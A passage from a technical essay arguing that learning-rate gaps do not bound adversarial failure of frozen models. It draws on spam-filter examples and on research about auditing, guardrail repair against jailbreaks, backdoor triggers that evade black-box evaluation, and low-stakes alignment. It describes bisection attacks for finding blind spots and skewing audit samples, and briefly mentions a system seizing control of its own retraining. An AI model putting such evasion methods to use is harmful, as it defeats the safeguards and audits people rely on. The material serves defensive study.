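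Their lower bound uses an adversary that limits how often it contradicts the learner. The adversary starts with $2^d$ rules, one for each path through a shattered tree. If nearly all the remaining rules agree with the learner's guess, contradicting it would eliminate nearly all of them. The adversary therefore contradicts the learner only when each possible label agrees with at least a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the remaining rules, and otherwise gives the label that most of them predict. With $\varepsilon$ around $2^{-\sqrt{d}}$, one contradiction shrinks the set of rules by a factor of at most $2^{\sqrt{d}}$. Chase and colleagues choose a list of inputs short enough that the rounds where the adversary follows the majority shrink the set only a little, but which still leaves only one rule at the end. Getting from $2^d$ rules to one then takes on the order of $\sqrt{d}$ contradictions.

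This differs from i.i.d. learning, where the hardest distributions stay hard even if the learner knows exactly how the inputs are generated, so unlabelled examples don't help in the worst case.

Two results from 2026 qualify these gains. Halving requires the learner to count the remaining labellings, which may be impossible in practice if there are too many to list. *The Complexity of Oracle-Efficient Realizable Transductive Learning* (Wu, 2026) considers learners limited to queries that return the rule that best fits a weighted set of examples, with the number of queries at most polynomial in $T$. Most practical training methods resemble these queries more than they resemble counting. With $N$ possible labellings, halving makes at most $\log_2 N$ mistakes, but for any such restricted learner there is a class on which that learner makes on the order of $\sqrt{T\log N}$. With a million rounds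 and $2^{1000}$ labellings, halving makes at most 1,000 mistakes, while the formula for the restricted learner gives about 32,000, up to a constant.

Livni and Singla found that a learner does not need most of the list. In their setting, an adversary fixes the whole sequence, including the labels, and the learner sees a random fraction $p$ of it before the rest arrives in the adversary's order. For the hardest class of VC dimension $d$, the lowest achievable regret is of order $d/p + \sqrt{dT}$. With $d = 1$ and a million emails, the two terms are equal at $p = 0.001$, which is a random preview of 1,000 emails. This preview reduces the regret for real thresholds from half a million mistakes to at most a few thousand, up to a constant, and the learner does not need the labels of the previewed emails.

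## Why the learning-rate gap does not bound the overstatement for a frozen model

The proposed bound rests on the idea that if an adversary's choice of examples does little harm to learning, an attacker's choice of inputs should do little harm to a finished model. For this to work, four things have to be true:

1. The two gaps describe the same object.
2. They count the same kind of loss.
3. The model goes on learning while someone attacks it.
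4. Worst-case learning rates describe the model and data at hand.

The third premise is false by definition for a frozen model, and the other three fail too often to rely on. The examples that show this are small enough to check by hand. Both the examples and the breakdown into four premises follow directly from the definitions, and only the results credited to a named work come from the literature.

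### A wrong rule that passes every test

Suppose the suspicion scores of ordinary emails vary continuously between 0 and 1, so that any exact score has probability zero. The class contains two filters. The first marks every email as valid. The second, which is correct, marks an email as spam only if its score is exactly 0.5. The provider trains on random emails, all of which turn out to be valid. Both filters fit them perfectly, and the provider freezes the first.

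The frozen filter has an i.i.d. failure rate of 0. An attacker who sends an email with a score of exactly 0.5 gets it through every time, so the adversarial failure rate and the overstatement are both 1.

Yet this class is very easy to learn. If one of the two filters is perfect, a learner that updates errs at most once, because the first mistake reveals which filter is right. If neither is perfect, regret over 10,000 emails is at most about 59 mistakes, by the bound for two-rule classes. Random data can cause about 40 of those, if every email has a score of 0.5 and a coin-flip label. The learning-rate gap is therefore at most about 19 mistakes in 10,000, or 0.002, and it shrinks at least as fast as $1/\sqrt{T}$. The overstatement stays at 1 as $T$ grows, so the ratio of overstatement to gap grows without limit, and no constant $C$ makes the bound hold.

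The zero probability simplifies the arithmetic, but the argument also holds for a small positive probability. *Beyond Statistical Learning* (György, Lattimore and colleagues, 2025) considers two rules for comparing a pair of numbers. One answers yes if the left number is at least as large as the right, the other only if it is strictly larger, so they disagree only on ties. Random 32-bit numbers tie about once in 4.3 billion pairs. The paper's theorem implies that with fewer than about 2.1 billion random examples, any learner has at least a one-in-four chance of failing to identify the right rule, for at least one of the two possible targets. A random test of ordinary size would also miss the error, but anyone could find it by entering the same number twice.

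Errors can be easy to find on purpose even if random sampling would never find them. Gilmer and colleagues mention the fast gradient sign method, an attack on image classifiers that nudges every pixel in the direction that increases the model's error. The images it produces take up zero volume in the space of all images, but most undefended models very probably fail on them.

*Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) shows that even a formula that also uses the test results could do little better than the learning-rate gap. Suppose two models behave identically except on a set of trigger inputs, where only one of them fails. If triggers have probability $\varepsilon$ under the evaluation distribution, $m$ random tests miss them all with probability $(1-\varepsilon)^m$, and the two models then produce the same results. If every input in deployment is a trigger,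 any estimate of the deployment failure rate is off by at least $(1-\varepsilon)^m/4$ on average over the two models. For $\varepsilon = 0.00001$ and 10,000 tests, this minimum average error is 0.23, even if the evaluator knows the model is one of these two. Choosing the tests cleverly may not help. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, Srivastava constructs triggers that someone with a secret key can produce, but no efficient evaluator without the key can tell the unsafe model from a safe one.

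### A correct rule from a class that no one can learn

The bound also misleads in the other direction. In the threshold example where any real number can be the cut-off, suppose the provider defines spam as any email that scores above 0.5, and freezes a filter with that cut-off. The filter never fails, so both failure rates are 0 and there is no overstatement.

Yet the learning-rate gap of this class tends to 1/2, the largest value it can take, because the adversary in the regret game can delay choosing the true cut-off for as long as it likes. An attacker facing the frozen filter cannot do this, because the definition of spam is already fixed. The learning-rate gap is therefore neither an upper nor a lower bound on the overstatement.

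### A cut-off learned from random examples

In the two examples so far, the provider either had bad luck with a tie or knew the answer in advance. A more ordinary provider would train on $n$ random emails and might set the cut-off at the lowest score among the spam in that sample. The ordering argument for the highest valid score applies here too, so the filter's error rate is at most $1/(n+1)$ on average, which is about the lowest theoretically possible.

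But its cut-off almost certainly sits slightly above the true one, and any spam that scores between them gets through. More examples narrow this range but don't eliminate it, so the adversarial failure rate is 1 however large $n$ is. More training data also increases the overstatement, from about 0.99 after 100 examples to about 0.9999 after 10,000.

A spammer who tried random emails would need about 10,000 attempts to hit a blind spot that has probability 0.0001. Bisection is much quicker. The spammer starts with a harmless message that gets through and a spam message that the filter catches, then writes one whose score lies halfway between theirs. If the new message is harmless, it replaces the harmless one, and if it is spam that the filter catches, it replaces the spam one. If it is spam that gets through, the search is over. The range between the two scores always contains the blind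 spot and halves with each failed attempt. If scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the search takes at most 14 attempts.

The gap for real thresholds is about 1/2, so the bound survives this example if $C$ is slightly more than 2, but then it only limits the overstatement to at most about 1. With that $C$, the bound can fail when scores and cut-offs are restricted to a grid. Suppose there are only $2^{20}$ evenly spaced scores and cut-offs, and all scores are equally likely. When some cut-off is perfect, an adversary can force only 20 mistakes, so over 10,000 emails the learning-rate gap is at most 0.002. The learner gets the cut-off exactly right only if its sample includes the lowest score that counts as spam, and 10,000 random emails miss any particular score 99% of the time. When they miss it, the overstatement is about 500 times the gap.

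### One class, many models

Dawid and Tewari define each learning rate for the best learner on the worst data, so it depends only on the class and the number of examples, not on a particular model. The exactly correct cut-off and the one that is off by 0.0001 belong to the same class, so the proposed bound gives them the same limit, although their overstatements differ by nearly 1.

A model doesn't determine its class either. A cut-off belongs to the class of all cut-offs, where the gap is about 1/2. It also belongs to the class that contains only itself, where regret, and therefore the gap, is always zero. And it belongs to the class of all possible rules on infinitely many emails, where the gap is zero because random data are already as bad as data can be. If every email is new and its label is a coin flip, a learner gets half of them wrong while some rule in the class gets them all right.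 So the limit for the same frozen filter is either roughly $C/2$ or zero, depending on which class the evaluator considers.

### What each gap subtracts

Regret compares a learner with the best rule in its class on the same inputs, while the overstatement compares one predictor's performance on two sources of inputs. The difference matters when an input defeats every rule in the class. Suppose a spammer copies the text of a legitimate newsletter and puts the advertisement in an attached picture. Every filter that looks only at words treats this email exactly like the newsletter. If the learner and the best filter in the class both let it through, the learner's regret doesn't increase, however many copies arrive, even though each copy is a failure for the people who receive it.

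This difference disappears if some rule in the class is perfect, because regret is then just the number of mistakes. Every class used above to test the bound contains a perfect rule, so the bound would still fail if regret were measured in absolute terms.

### Repeating a mistake

The learning-rate gap fails to bound the overstatement for a frozen model mainly because the rates are for a model that keeps learning. In the two-rule class, a learner that updates makes its error only once, which averages to $1/T$ errors per round over $T$ rounds. The frozen filter makes the same error in all $T$ rounds if the attacker keeps sending the same email.

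Goodfellow (2019), in *A Research Agenda*, works through this for an image classifier with a 2% error rate. An attacker who submits random test images needs 50 attempts on average to find a mistake, and can then resubmit that image for the rest of the session. If the attacker may submit $m$ images and the ordinary error rate is $r$, the error rate under attack is roughly

$$\tilde r = \frac{m - 1/r}{m}.$$

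With 10,000 submissions, an ordinary error rate of 2% gives an $\tilde r$ of about 99.5%. Keeping $\tilde r$ to 5% would require an ordinary error rate of about 0.01%, or lower still with more submissions.

Goodfellow calls any fixed model a "sitting duck" and considers whether randomness would help. If the model draws its answers from fixed probabilities, a mistake may not repeat, so the attacker has to track how often each input works. But if the model is wrong more often than right on some input, the attacker can keep the failure rate above 50% by sending that input repeatedly. Letting the model decline a fixed set of inputs doesn't help unless the set includes every input on which it would err.

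*Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) makes the same point in learning-theory terms. Even if the true rule belongs to a class of finite VC dimension, an adversary who has found one error of a classifier can build an entire test set from it. If a model is deterministic and the attacker can send any input and knows where the model fails, the adversarial failure rate is always 0 or 1. A model with any failure therefore has an overstatement of $1-p$, where $p$ is its i.i.d. failure rate, so a valid upper bound below $1-p$ would prove that the model has no failures. The number of training examples and a Littlestone dimension are unlikely to be enough to prove that.

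The learning-theory guarantee holds again if the defender sees each successful attack and updates. *Adversarially Robust Learning with Unknown Perturbation Sets* (Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro, 2021) shows that the Littlestone dimension can then limit the total number of successful attacks. The paper warns that a predictor fixed after training may do much worse once the attacker adapts to it.

### Worst-case rates and real learning curves

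The i.i.d. rate assumes the worst possible distribution for each sample size, and that distribution may change as the sample grows. A real data source usually stays the same while the developer collects more examples. *A Theory of Universal Learning* (Bousquet, Hanneke and colleagues, 2020) studies how fast error can fall when the distribution stays fixed, assuming a perfect rule exists. Apart from trivial classes, it finds only three possibilities: the best guaranteed error rate falls exponentially, falls like $1/n$, or can fall arbitrarily slowly. *A Theory of Universal Agnostic Learning* (2026) drops the assumption of a perfect rule and finds four possibilities.

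Every finite class, including the grid of $2^{20}$ cut-offs, is in the exponential group. With ten million random emails instead of 10,000, the chance of missing the decisive score drops from 99% to less than 0.01%, and the overstatement then usually vanishes. The worst-case rate does not reflect this drop. With real-valued cut-offs, $1/n$ is the best possible rate even for a fixed source, and a blind spot remains at any sample size. But even the true learning curve does not measure error on inputs that the source never produces. For example, the two-rule class is also finite, and its frozen filter has zero error on ordinary mail from the start.

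For neural networks, worst-case rates are so pessimistic that the proposed bound would be useless even if it were true. *Online Learning of Neural Networks* (Daniely, Mehalel and Mossel, 2025) shows that when neurons output only a sign, an adversary can force unlimited mistakes unless the inputs keep some distance from the decision boundary. This holds even for a network with a single input and a single output neuron. Without that distance, the learning-rate gap is about 1/2. The learned cut-off requires $C$ to be at least 2, so the bound would limit the overstatement only to about 1.

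Daniely and colleagues do get a finite limit on the number of mistakes if every neuron in a network of depth $L$ classifies its inputs with a margin of at least $\gamma$. With $Y$ possible labels, the limit is of order $\log Y/\gamma^{4L+2}$, ignoring smaller factors. For three layers and a margin of 0.1, this is around $10^{14}$. The margin is also an assumption about the inputs, and an attacker looking for failures of a frozen model has every reason to choose inputs that violate it.

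### Models come from learners

One could object that a deployed model is produced by training, not picked arbitrarily from a class of rules. The complexity of the class affects what training can find, so it should also affect robustness.

It does affect the i.i.d. failure rate, and therefore how long an attacker who tries random inputs has to wait. But the learned cut-off came from a nearly optimal learner, and its adversarial failure rate was still 1. György and colleagues also examine whether practical training methods have a bias that steers them to the correct rule. In their comparison task, swapping the left and right numbers and flipping every answer turns "at least as large" into "strictly larger". A learner that treats all input positions alike and both labels alike therefore can't favor one rule over the other until its training data includes a tie. Multilayer perceptrons, a basic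 kind of neural network, have both symmetries under ordinary gradient training with a suitable random start, so they need billions of random examples for 32-bit numbers, even if the target is one specific rule rather than the worse of the two.

The objection is stronger if training includes attacks. Montasser and colleagues give the learner a perfect attack oracle, which takes a filter and an email and either returns an allowed alteration that fools the filter or confirms that none exists. The learner updates on every successful alteration of its training emails and stops when the oracle finds no more. If some rule in the class withstands all the allowed alterations, the learner eventually stops, because it makes at most $d$ mistakes, where $d$ is the Littlestone dimension of the class. With about $(d + \log(1/\delta))/\varepsilon$ training emails, the probability is $1-\delta$ that at most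 a fraction $\varepsilon$ of new random emails have an allowed alteration that fools the frozen filter. For $d = 20$, $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0.05$, that is about 2,300 emails, up to a constant factor.

So the Littlestone dimension can help guarantee some robustness for a frozen model, but only on average over random starting emails. Up to 1% of those emails may still be vulnerable, and a spammer who can choose where to start will choose one of them. Goodfellow makes the same criticism of the standard robustness measures, which also start from random inputs. Montasser and colleagues also found a more elaborate learner whose training set need not grow with the Littlestone dimension. For that learner, the dimension affects only how often it must call the oracle, so a larger value means more work in training rather than a less robust result.

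### Letting the model decline

Goldwasser and colleagues offer a different fix, which lets the filter look at a whole batch of emails and then decline to classify some of them. Their algorithm searches for another rule in the class that classifies the training emails the same way as the trained filter but classifies many of the new ones differently, and it declines the emails on which the two rules differ. If a spammer sends a thousand emails into the blind spot of a learned cut-off, a slightly lower cut-off fits the training data just as well but classifies all thousand differently, so the filter declines them.

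With $n$ training emails and $n$ new ones, both the error rate on the new emails and the share of ordinary mail that the filter declines are at most of order $\sqrt{d/n}$, ignoring logarithmic factors, where $d$ is the VC dimension. This guarantee holds for arbitrary inputs and doesn't depend on the Littlestone dimension. It doesn't cover a model that must answer each input as it arrives, and it sets no absolute limit on how much of the incoming mail the filter may decline. A lone email in the blind spot can also get through, because one disagreement isn't enough to make the filter decline it.

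*Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions* (2026) handles inputs one at a time instead of in a batch. Its bound on mistakes and needless abstentions grows like $d^2T^{3/4}$, again ignoring logarithmic factors. But this learner updates as it goes, and the guarantee for every class of finite VC dimension applies only to adversaries who fix their inputs in advance.

### Describing the failures instead

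For yes-or-no predictors with a fixed true rule, the bound still fails if we measure the complexity of the predictors' failure sets instead of the predictors themselves. A failure set contains the inputs on which a predictor and the true rule disagree. Replacing each prediction with "right" or "wrong" only swaps the two labels on some inputs, so the old and new classes shatter the same sets and trees. Both dimensions stay the same, and the counterexamples still apply.

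If a class of failure sets has finite VC dimension, one sufficiently large random test set gives accurate i.i.d. failure rates for all the models in the class at once, so developers can use it to choose among them without making the estimates inaccurate. Alon and colleagues prove an adversarial counterpart in which attackers generate a stream of inputs and see which ones the evaluator samples. If the class has Littlestone dimension $d$, a random sample of about $(d + \log(1/\delta))/\varepsilon^2$ inputs estimates the share of the stream in each failure set to within $\varepsilon$, with probability at least $1 - \delta$, however long the stream is. For $d = 20$, $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0.05$, that is about 230,000 inputs, up to a constant. An evaluator could therefore monitor attacks on a deployed model by checking only a sample of the traffic. But the sample measures only the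 attacks that people have actually sent. It would correctly show a failure rate of 100% if all of them succeeded, and it does not limit how often future attacks can succeed.

To rule out adversarial failures from a random test, an evaluator would need to know how small a failure set can be. If every flawed model in the class failed on at least 0.1% of ordinary inputs, 3,000 random tests without a failure would show with 95% confidence that the model had no flaw to exploit. György and colleagues' theorem depends on the same kind of quantity, the smallest probability that two rules in the class disagree. Neither the VC dimension nor the Littlestone dimension measures this quantity. Both equal 1 in the two-rule class, where the smallest nonempty failure set has probability zero.

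## What the learning-rate gap does bound

A learning rate describes a learner who responds to each new example, so it can provide guarantees for people who respond during an attack. An auditor who reads a random sample of live traffic can use the Littlestone dimension to decide how large the sample must be. A defender who repairs a model after each failure can use the Littlestone dimension to limit the total number of failures. Both guarantees come from the adversarial learning rate, and the learning-rate gap measures how much weaker they are than the guarantees for random data.

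### Auditing traffic that attackers choose

Suppose the mail provider's staff read a random sample of incoming emails to estimate how many the frozen filter missorts. Spammers may learn which emails the staff have read, for example because the provider then blocks the sender, and adjust what they send next. Ben-Eliezer and Yogev (2019) study this as a game in *The Adversarial Robustness of Sampling*. In each of $n$ rounds, the attacker picks an email, the auditor decides at random whether to add it to the sample, and the attacker sees the decision before picking the next one. The attacker wants the sample to misrepresent the full set of $n$ emails.

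If the auditor decides in advance what counts as a failure, the attacker can achieve very little. Let $B$ be the set of emails that the filter missorts, and suppose the auditor keeps each email with probability $q$. Write $s_t = 1$ if the auditor keeps email $t$ and $s_t = 0$ otherwise. Dividing the number of failures in the sample by $q$ gives an estimate of the number in the stream. After $i$ emails, the error of this estimate is

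$$D_i = \sum_{t=1}^{i} \Big(\frac{s_t}{q} - 1\Big)\,\mathbb{1}[x_t \in B].$$

The attacker must choose $x_t$ before the auditor tosses the coin, so the next email changes the error by zero on average, whatever happened before. A process with this property is called a martingale. If its steps are small compared with the total, it rarely moves far from where it started, even if an opponent influences each step.

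A similar argument covers reservoir sampling, in which the auditor always holds exactly $k$ emails and lets email number $i$ replace a random one of them with probability $k/i$. *The Adversarial Robustness of Sketching and Streaming Algorithms* (2026) gives a recent version of the proof. According to Ben-Eliezer and Yogev, a reservoir of $2\ln(2/\delta)/\varepsilon^2$ emails is enough to estimate the share of failures to within $\varepsilon$ with probability at least $1-\delta$. For $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0.05$, that is about 74,000 emails, four times what Hoeffding's inequality requires for i.i.d. data. The formula contains neither a VC nor a Littlestone dimension, so an auditor who checks one frozen model against one fixed criterion doesn't need learning rates.

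They start to matter when the auditor uses the sample to choose among many models or many criteria. Suppose every email in the stream is spam, and the provider wants to switch to the highest cut-off that still catches all the spam its staff have read. Spammers can exploit this with a bisection attack, adapted from Ben-Eliezer and Yogev. The first email scores 0.5. If the staff read it, the next one scores lower, and if they don't, the next one scores higher, always at the midpoint of the remaining range. Every email the staff read therefore scores higher than every email they didn't read. If they read 40,000 out of a million, the provider's new cut-off catches all 40,000 and misses the other 960,000, so its failure rate is 0% in the sample and 96% in the stream.

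With a finite number of criteria, a larger sample solves the problem. The auditor can divide the permitted error probability $\delta$ equally among $N$ criteria, which replaces $\ln(2/\delta)$ with $\ln(2/\delta) + \ln N$. A thousand criteria then require about 212,000 emails, less than three times as many as one criterion does. The $2^{20}$ cut-offs on a grid require about 351,000.

The formula of Alon and colleagues, $(d + \log(1/\delta))/\varepsilon^2$, replaces $\ln N$ with the Littlestone dimension $d$, so the result also covers infinite classes. With the same $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$, it gives about 40,000 emails for $d = 1$ and 230,000 for $d = 20$, both up to the same constant. They also proved a converse, that no fixed sample size works for streams of every length unless the Littlestone dimension is finite. Finite VC dimension is not enough, because the cut-offs in the bisection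 attack have VC dimension 1.

The same dimension governs learning and auditing because both problems depend on how well coin flips can be fitted. In part of the proof, an adversary presents items one at a time, and a painter tosses a coin to colour each one red or blue, trying to keep every failure set evenly split between the colours. A failure set that ends up mostly red agrees by chance with the coin flips, and sequential Rademacher complexity measures how large that agreement can get.

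The bisection attack is less of a threat in practice than it looks, because over a million emails it needs scores with about a million binary digits. Ben-Eliezer and Yogev's improved version needs fewer possible scores, but for a million emails the number of possible scores still has almost 500 decimal digits. An auditor who wants accurate estimates throughout the stream, and not just at the end, needs only a slightly larger sample. Alon and colleagues show that reservoir sampling then adds only a term of order $\log\log n$ to the numerator of the sample-size bound, and $\ln\ln n$ is about 3 for a billion emails.

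Because an audit covers only past traffic, spammers can still send only harmless mail in January and start exploiting the filter in February. But an audit can limit how long they continue unnoticed. If the staff read a random 1% of all email, the chance that they miss 300 successful spam messages in a row is $0.99^{300}$, or about 5%, however the spammers time them. Once the staff find one, they can repair the filter.

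### Repairing the filter after each break

Suppose the filter with $2^{20}$ possible cut-offs, one of which is correct, has to sort a million emails. If the provider always uses the middle one of the cut-offs that still fit every label, each mistake rules out at least half of them. After 20 mistakes only the correct cut-off is left, so the filter makes no more mistakes, whatever the spammers write.

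On random emails, the learner that sets its cut-off at the highest valid score makes about 14 mistakes. Compare both figures with a frozen filter whose cut-off is one step too high on the grid, assuming that ordinary scores are spread evenly:

| Expected mistakes in a million emails | Random emails | Emails an adversary chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Filter that learns from scratch and updates | about 14 | at most 20 |
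| Frozen filter, cut-off one step too high | about 1 | up to 1,000,000 |

The frozen filter does best on random emails, because it starts with an almost perfect cut-off, but by far the worst under attack. The updating filter makes only about six more mistakes on adversarially chosen emails than on random ones.

Training on random emails before release lowers the limit of 20 mistakes. After 10,000 evenly spread emails, about 200 cut-offs on average still fit the data, so an adversary can force at most seven or eight further mistakes on average. Even a filter that does well on ordinary mail may still make these mistakes in use, whenever someone sends the emails that expose them. The lower limit holds if the provider keeps updating the filter.

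This guarantee holds only if the class contains a correct rule, because updates don't help against spam that defeats every filter in the class, as the copied newsletter does. Otherwise, the guarantee limits mistakes to the number made by the best fixed cut-off plus a term of order $\sqrt{20T}$, or roughly 4,500 for a million emails. If the best cut-off missorts 10% of those emails, the total can exceed 100,000.

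It also needs the true label after every failure. If the provider learns true labels only from the 1% of emails that its staff read, each mistake has a 1% chance of leading to a repair. There can be at most 20 repairs, so the upper bound on the expected number of mistakes rises from 20 to 2,000. False labels do more damage. If spammers get the provider to accept even one, the provider may permanently rule out the correct cut-off.

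The update also has to be immediate. If a repair takes effect only after $k$ emails, a spammer can resend the same successful message until then, and the limit grows to $20k$. That is 200,000 mistakes for $k = 10{,}000$ and a million for $k = 50{,}000$, at which point the guarantee is no better than having none.

### How quickly developers repair real safeguards

For language models, the counterpart of a successful spam message is a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to do something its safeguards should prevent. Many developers put a guardrail in front of the model, a separate and usually smaller classifier that screens requests and answers, because retraining it takes much less compute than retraining the model. *Self-Evolving Defense* (2026) points out that if the guardrail stays fixed, an attacker can learn from every blocked attempt without the guardrail improving. In its experiments,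 two attacks that revise their prompts as they go defeated both fixed defences it tested.

Developers can often repair a guardrail with very little data. *Rapid Response* (2024) found that fine-tuning a guardrail on a few observed jailbreaks substantially reduced the success of similar attacks and modestly increased refusals of harmless requests. The method relied on generating many training variants of each observed attack. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) updated a single guardrail for ten attacks in sequence, and the final version blocked all ten, so later repairs did not undo earlier ones.

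*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for repairing a commercial guardrail from the security company Sangfor. Once staff confirm a new kind of attack and supply at least 30 examples, the system generates about 4,000 training examples, checks them, retrains the guardrail and tests it on old and new threats. A round takes 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of human work, compared with 40 to 90 hours by hand. Between April and June 2026, the system repaired the guardrail against 14 of 15 new threats. The exception was an attack in a language in which the models that write the training data were too weak.

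These times determine $k$. For a guardrail that handles 100,000 requests a day, a 16-hour repair means a delay of about 67,000 requests. Twenty such delays could expose 1.3 million requests, more than the whole stream in the million-email example but only about 4% of a year's traffic. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) gives longer times for its safeguards against help with weapons of mass destruction. Adjusting its classifiers can often take 1 to 10 days, and attacks that expose a fundamental weakness can take weeks to months. Anthropic has since drafted a severity scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks, and it may rate a jailbreak as more severe if there is no quick fix.

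Repair also depends on someone noticing the attack. Anthropic's 2025 report lists classifiers that re-examine past conversations, rewards for outsiders who report jailbreaks, and contractors who watch forums and black markets. Automatic detection can miss attacks. Ming and colleagues ran AdaptiveGuard on false claims about national territory, which look like ordinary text. Its detector for unusual inputs did not flag them, so the guardrail did not adapt and scored 19 out of 100 on a measure that combines missed attacks and false alarms. Sangfor's system reached 99 after its repair, but it relies on staff to confirm each threat. The developers kept that step to make it harder for attackers to feed the system false examples.

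Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025), in *JailbreaksOverTime*, tried to keep a jailbreak detector up to date without human labels. They collected 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests from February to December 2023. When they trained a detector on the first month and then froze it, it missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later. Retraining every week with the detector's own outputs as labels cut the miss rate from 4% to 0.3% at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, and worked as well as retraining on human labels. This works because most jailbreaks change slowly, so the detector still recognises nearly all the new ones. But when an attack is completely new, the detector labels it harmless and is then retrained on that label. The method also assumes that attackers do not tailor their prompts to the detector.

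For such cases, Piet and colleagues separate the suspected jailbreak from its harmful request, attach the jailbreak to other requests known to be harmful, and check whether a model answers them. This method missed more attacks overall than the retrained detector, but it caught some that the detector had missed.

So developers can repair safeguards within days, but they do not know how many repairs they will need. In the filter example, each mistake eliminates half of the remaining cut-offs. No one has shown that a repair to a guardrail makes comparable progress, and the known limits on how many mistakes a neural network can make against an adversary are far too large to be useful. A repaired guardrail that catches nearly all recorded examples of a technique may still miss variants that an attacker writes in response.

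### When single mistakes are cheap

Researchers in AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend, call a situation low-stakes if no small number of decisions matters much. People then care only about average behaviour over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain, so a limit on total losses is good enough.

Suppose a system makes $T$ decisions. Let $\rho$ be the most that any single decision can change the expected value of the outcome, if the system behaves as intended from then on. Let $k$ be the retraining delay, counted in decisions, so that before decision $t+k$ the developers can train the system on everything up to decision $t$. The goal in the low-stakes setting is for the total value to fall short of what a well-aligned system would achieve by at most

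$$O(\rho k\sqrt{T}).$$

The factor $\sqrt{T}$ comes from a regret bound, $k$ accounts for mistakes that recur until retraining corrects them, and $\rho$ converts mistakes into losses. Suppose a missorted email costs one dollar, the delay is 100 emails and the constant hidden in the $O$ is 1. The permitted loss is then 100,000 dollars over a million emails, or ten cents per email, and one million dollars over a hundred million emails, or one cent per email. Since $T$ decisions cannot lose more than $\rho T$, the target is informative only if $k$ is smaller than $\sqrt{T}$, which for a million decisions means a delay of fewer than 1,000.

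If a system meets this target, its developers don't need to predict what attackers will send. When the inputs change, the system may do badly for a while, but the losses stay small and retraining corrects it. Developers still need a training signal that scores the system's decisions correctly. Without one, the system can still fail badly even if no single decision matters much, because thousands of small decisions that people cannot evaluate may add up to a situation no one wanted.

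The target is also unproven for neural networks. Stochastic gradient descent, the standard way to train them, has a proven regret of order $\sqrt{T}$ for convex losses, but neural network losses are not convex. Researchers who expect similar behaviour in practice rely on experience training these networks, and they need to assume that training can find a well-aligned model.

When one failure is catastrophic, the bound is of little use even if it holds. With a million decisions and a delay of one, it permits a loss of $1{,}000\rho$, which equals a thousand catastrophes if $\rho$ is the loss from one. The updating filter's limit of 20 mistakes would also be too high if each mistake could cause a catastrophe. Regret bounds also rely on the learner always getting another round. A failure that destroys the system, or lets it take control of its own retraining, may leave no one able to make the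 repair.

### Asking for help before a mistake

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2025), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, look for guarantees that hold when mistakes are irreparable. In each round, an agent sees an input and either acts or asks a mentor, such as a doctor who supervises a medical AI. Let $\mu_t$ be the chance that round $t$ passes without a catastrophe if none has happened before. The agent tries to maximise the chance of getting through every round, which is the product

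$$\prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t.$$

This is much more demanding than a low average loss. An agent with a 99.9% chance of avoiding catastrophe in each round loses only 0.001 more per round than a perfect agent, but its chance of avoiding catastrophe for 10,000 rounds is less than 0.005%. Regret is the logarithm of the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe minus the logarithm of the agent's. Total regret therefore has to go to zero, which means average regret has to shrink faster than $1/T$.

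The agent never observes $\mu_t$, and it can't safely experiment. Plaut and colleagues instead assume what they call local generalization. If $\pi(x)$ is the action the mentor would take on input $x$, then using the mentor's action for a similar input $x'$ costs at most an amount proportional to the distance between the two:

$$\big|\mu_t(x, \pi(x)) - \mu_t(x, \pi(x'))\big| \le L\,\|x - x'\|.$$

For instance, if a doctor says that a 3 mm spot on an X-ray is harmless, a 3.1 mm spot in the same place is probably harmless too.

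Even with this assumption and random inputs, occasional questions aren't enough in general. For example, the inputs might lie between 0 and 1, with that range divided into 100,000 sections that each have their own correct action. Over a million rounds, an agent that asks 10,000 questions learns the correct action in at most 10,000 sections and must guess in the rest. Each wrong guess adds very little risk, but with $L = 1$ the agent's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe is only about 30%, even if the mentor would never cause one. Plaut and colleagues prove that as $T$ grows, the worst-case chance of avoiding catastrophe approaches zero for any agent that asks questions in a share of rounds that also approaches zero.

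The result changes if the mentor's policy belongs to a class of finite Littlestone dimension. Total regret and the share of rounds in which the agent queries the mentor then both go to zero, even if an adversary picks the inputs. The agent runs a standard online learning algorithm that occasionally queries the mentor at random. It also queries whenever an input is too far from every input on which the mentor took the action the agent is considering. The learning algorithm limits the number of wrong actions, and the distance rule limits how much regret each one adds.

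How fast they do so depends on $n$, the number of dimensions of the input. Ignoring constants and logarithms, regret is of order $T^{-1/(2n+1)}$ and the number of questions is of order $T^{(4n+1)/(4n+2)}$. With one dimension and a million rounds, the agent asks in about 10% of rounds, and its chance of avoiding catastrophe is within about 1% of the mentor's. With ten dimensions, which is still far fewer than language models work with, it asks in 72% of rounds, and the bound allows its chance of avoiding catastrophe to be 40% lower than the mentor's.

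Local generalization is also hard to justify against attackers. With a spam cut-off at 0.5, emails that score 0.499 and 0.501 are close together but need opposite labels, so the assumption holds only if missorting an email near the cut-off does almost no harm. An attacker will look for inputs that resemble harmless ones but have very different consequences. Plaut and colleagues show that without the assumption, avoiding catastrophe is impossible for some classes of finite VC dimension, even when inputs are close to random. They leave open whether finite VC dimension is always enough against fully adversarial inputs when the assumption does hold, although it is enough for at least some classes with infinite Littlestone dimension.

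### Declining to answer

An agent that declines to answer does not need a mentor to be available, and the Littlestone dimension may then no longer matter. *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (Goel, Hanneke and colleagues, 2023) considers a stream of i.i.d. inputs into which an adversary can insert any number of others. The learner is penalized for every wrong answer and for every ordinary input it declines. Declining an inserted input is not penalized, but the learner never finds out which inputs the adversary inserted. Some rule in the class labels every input correctly, and the learner sees the true label after each round.

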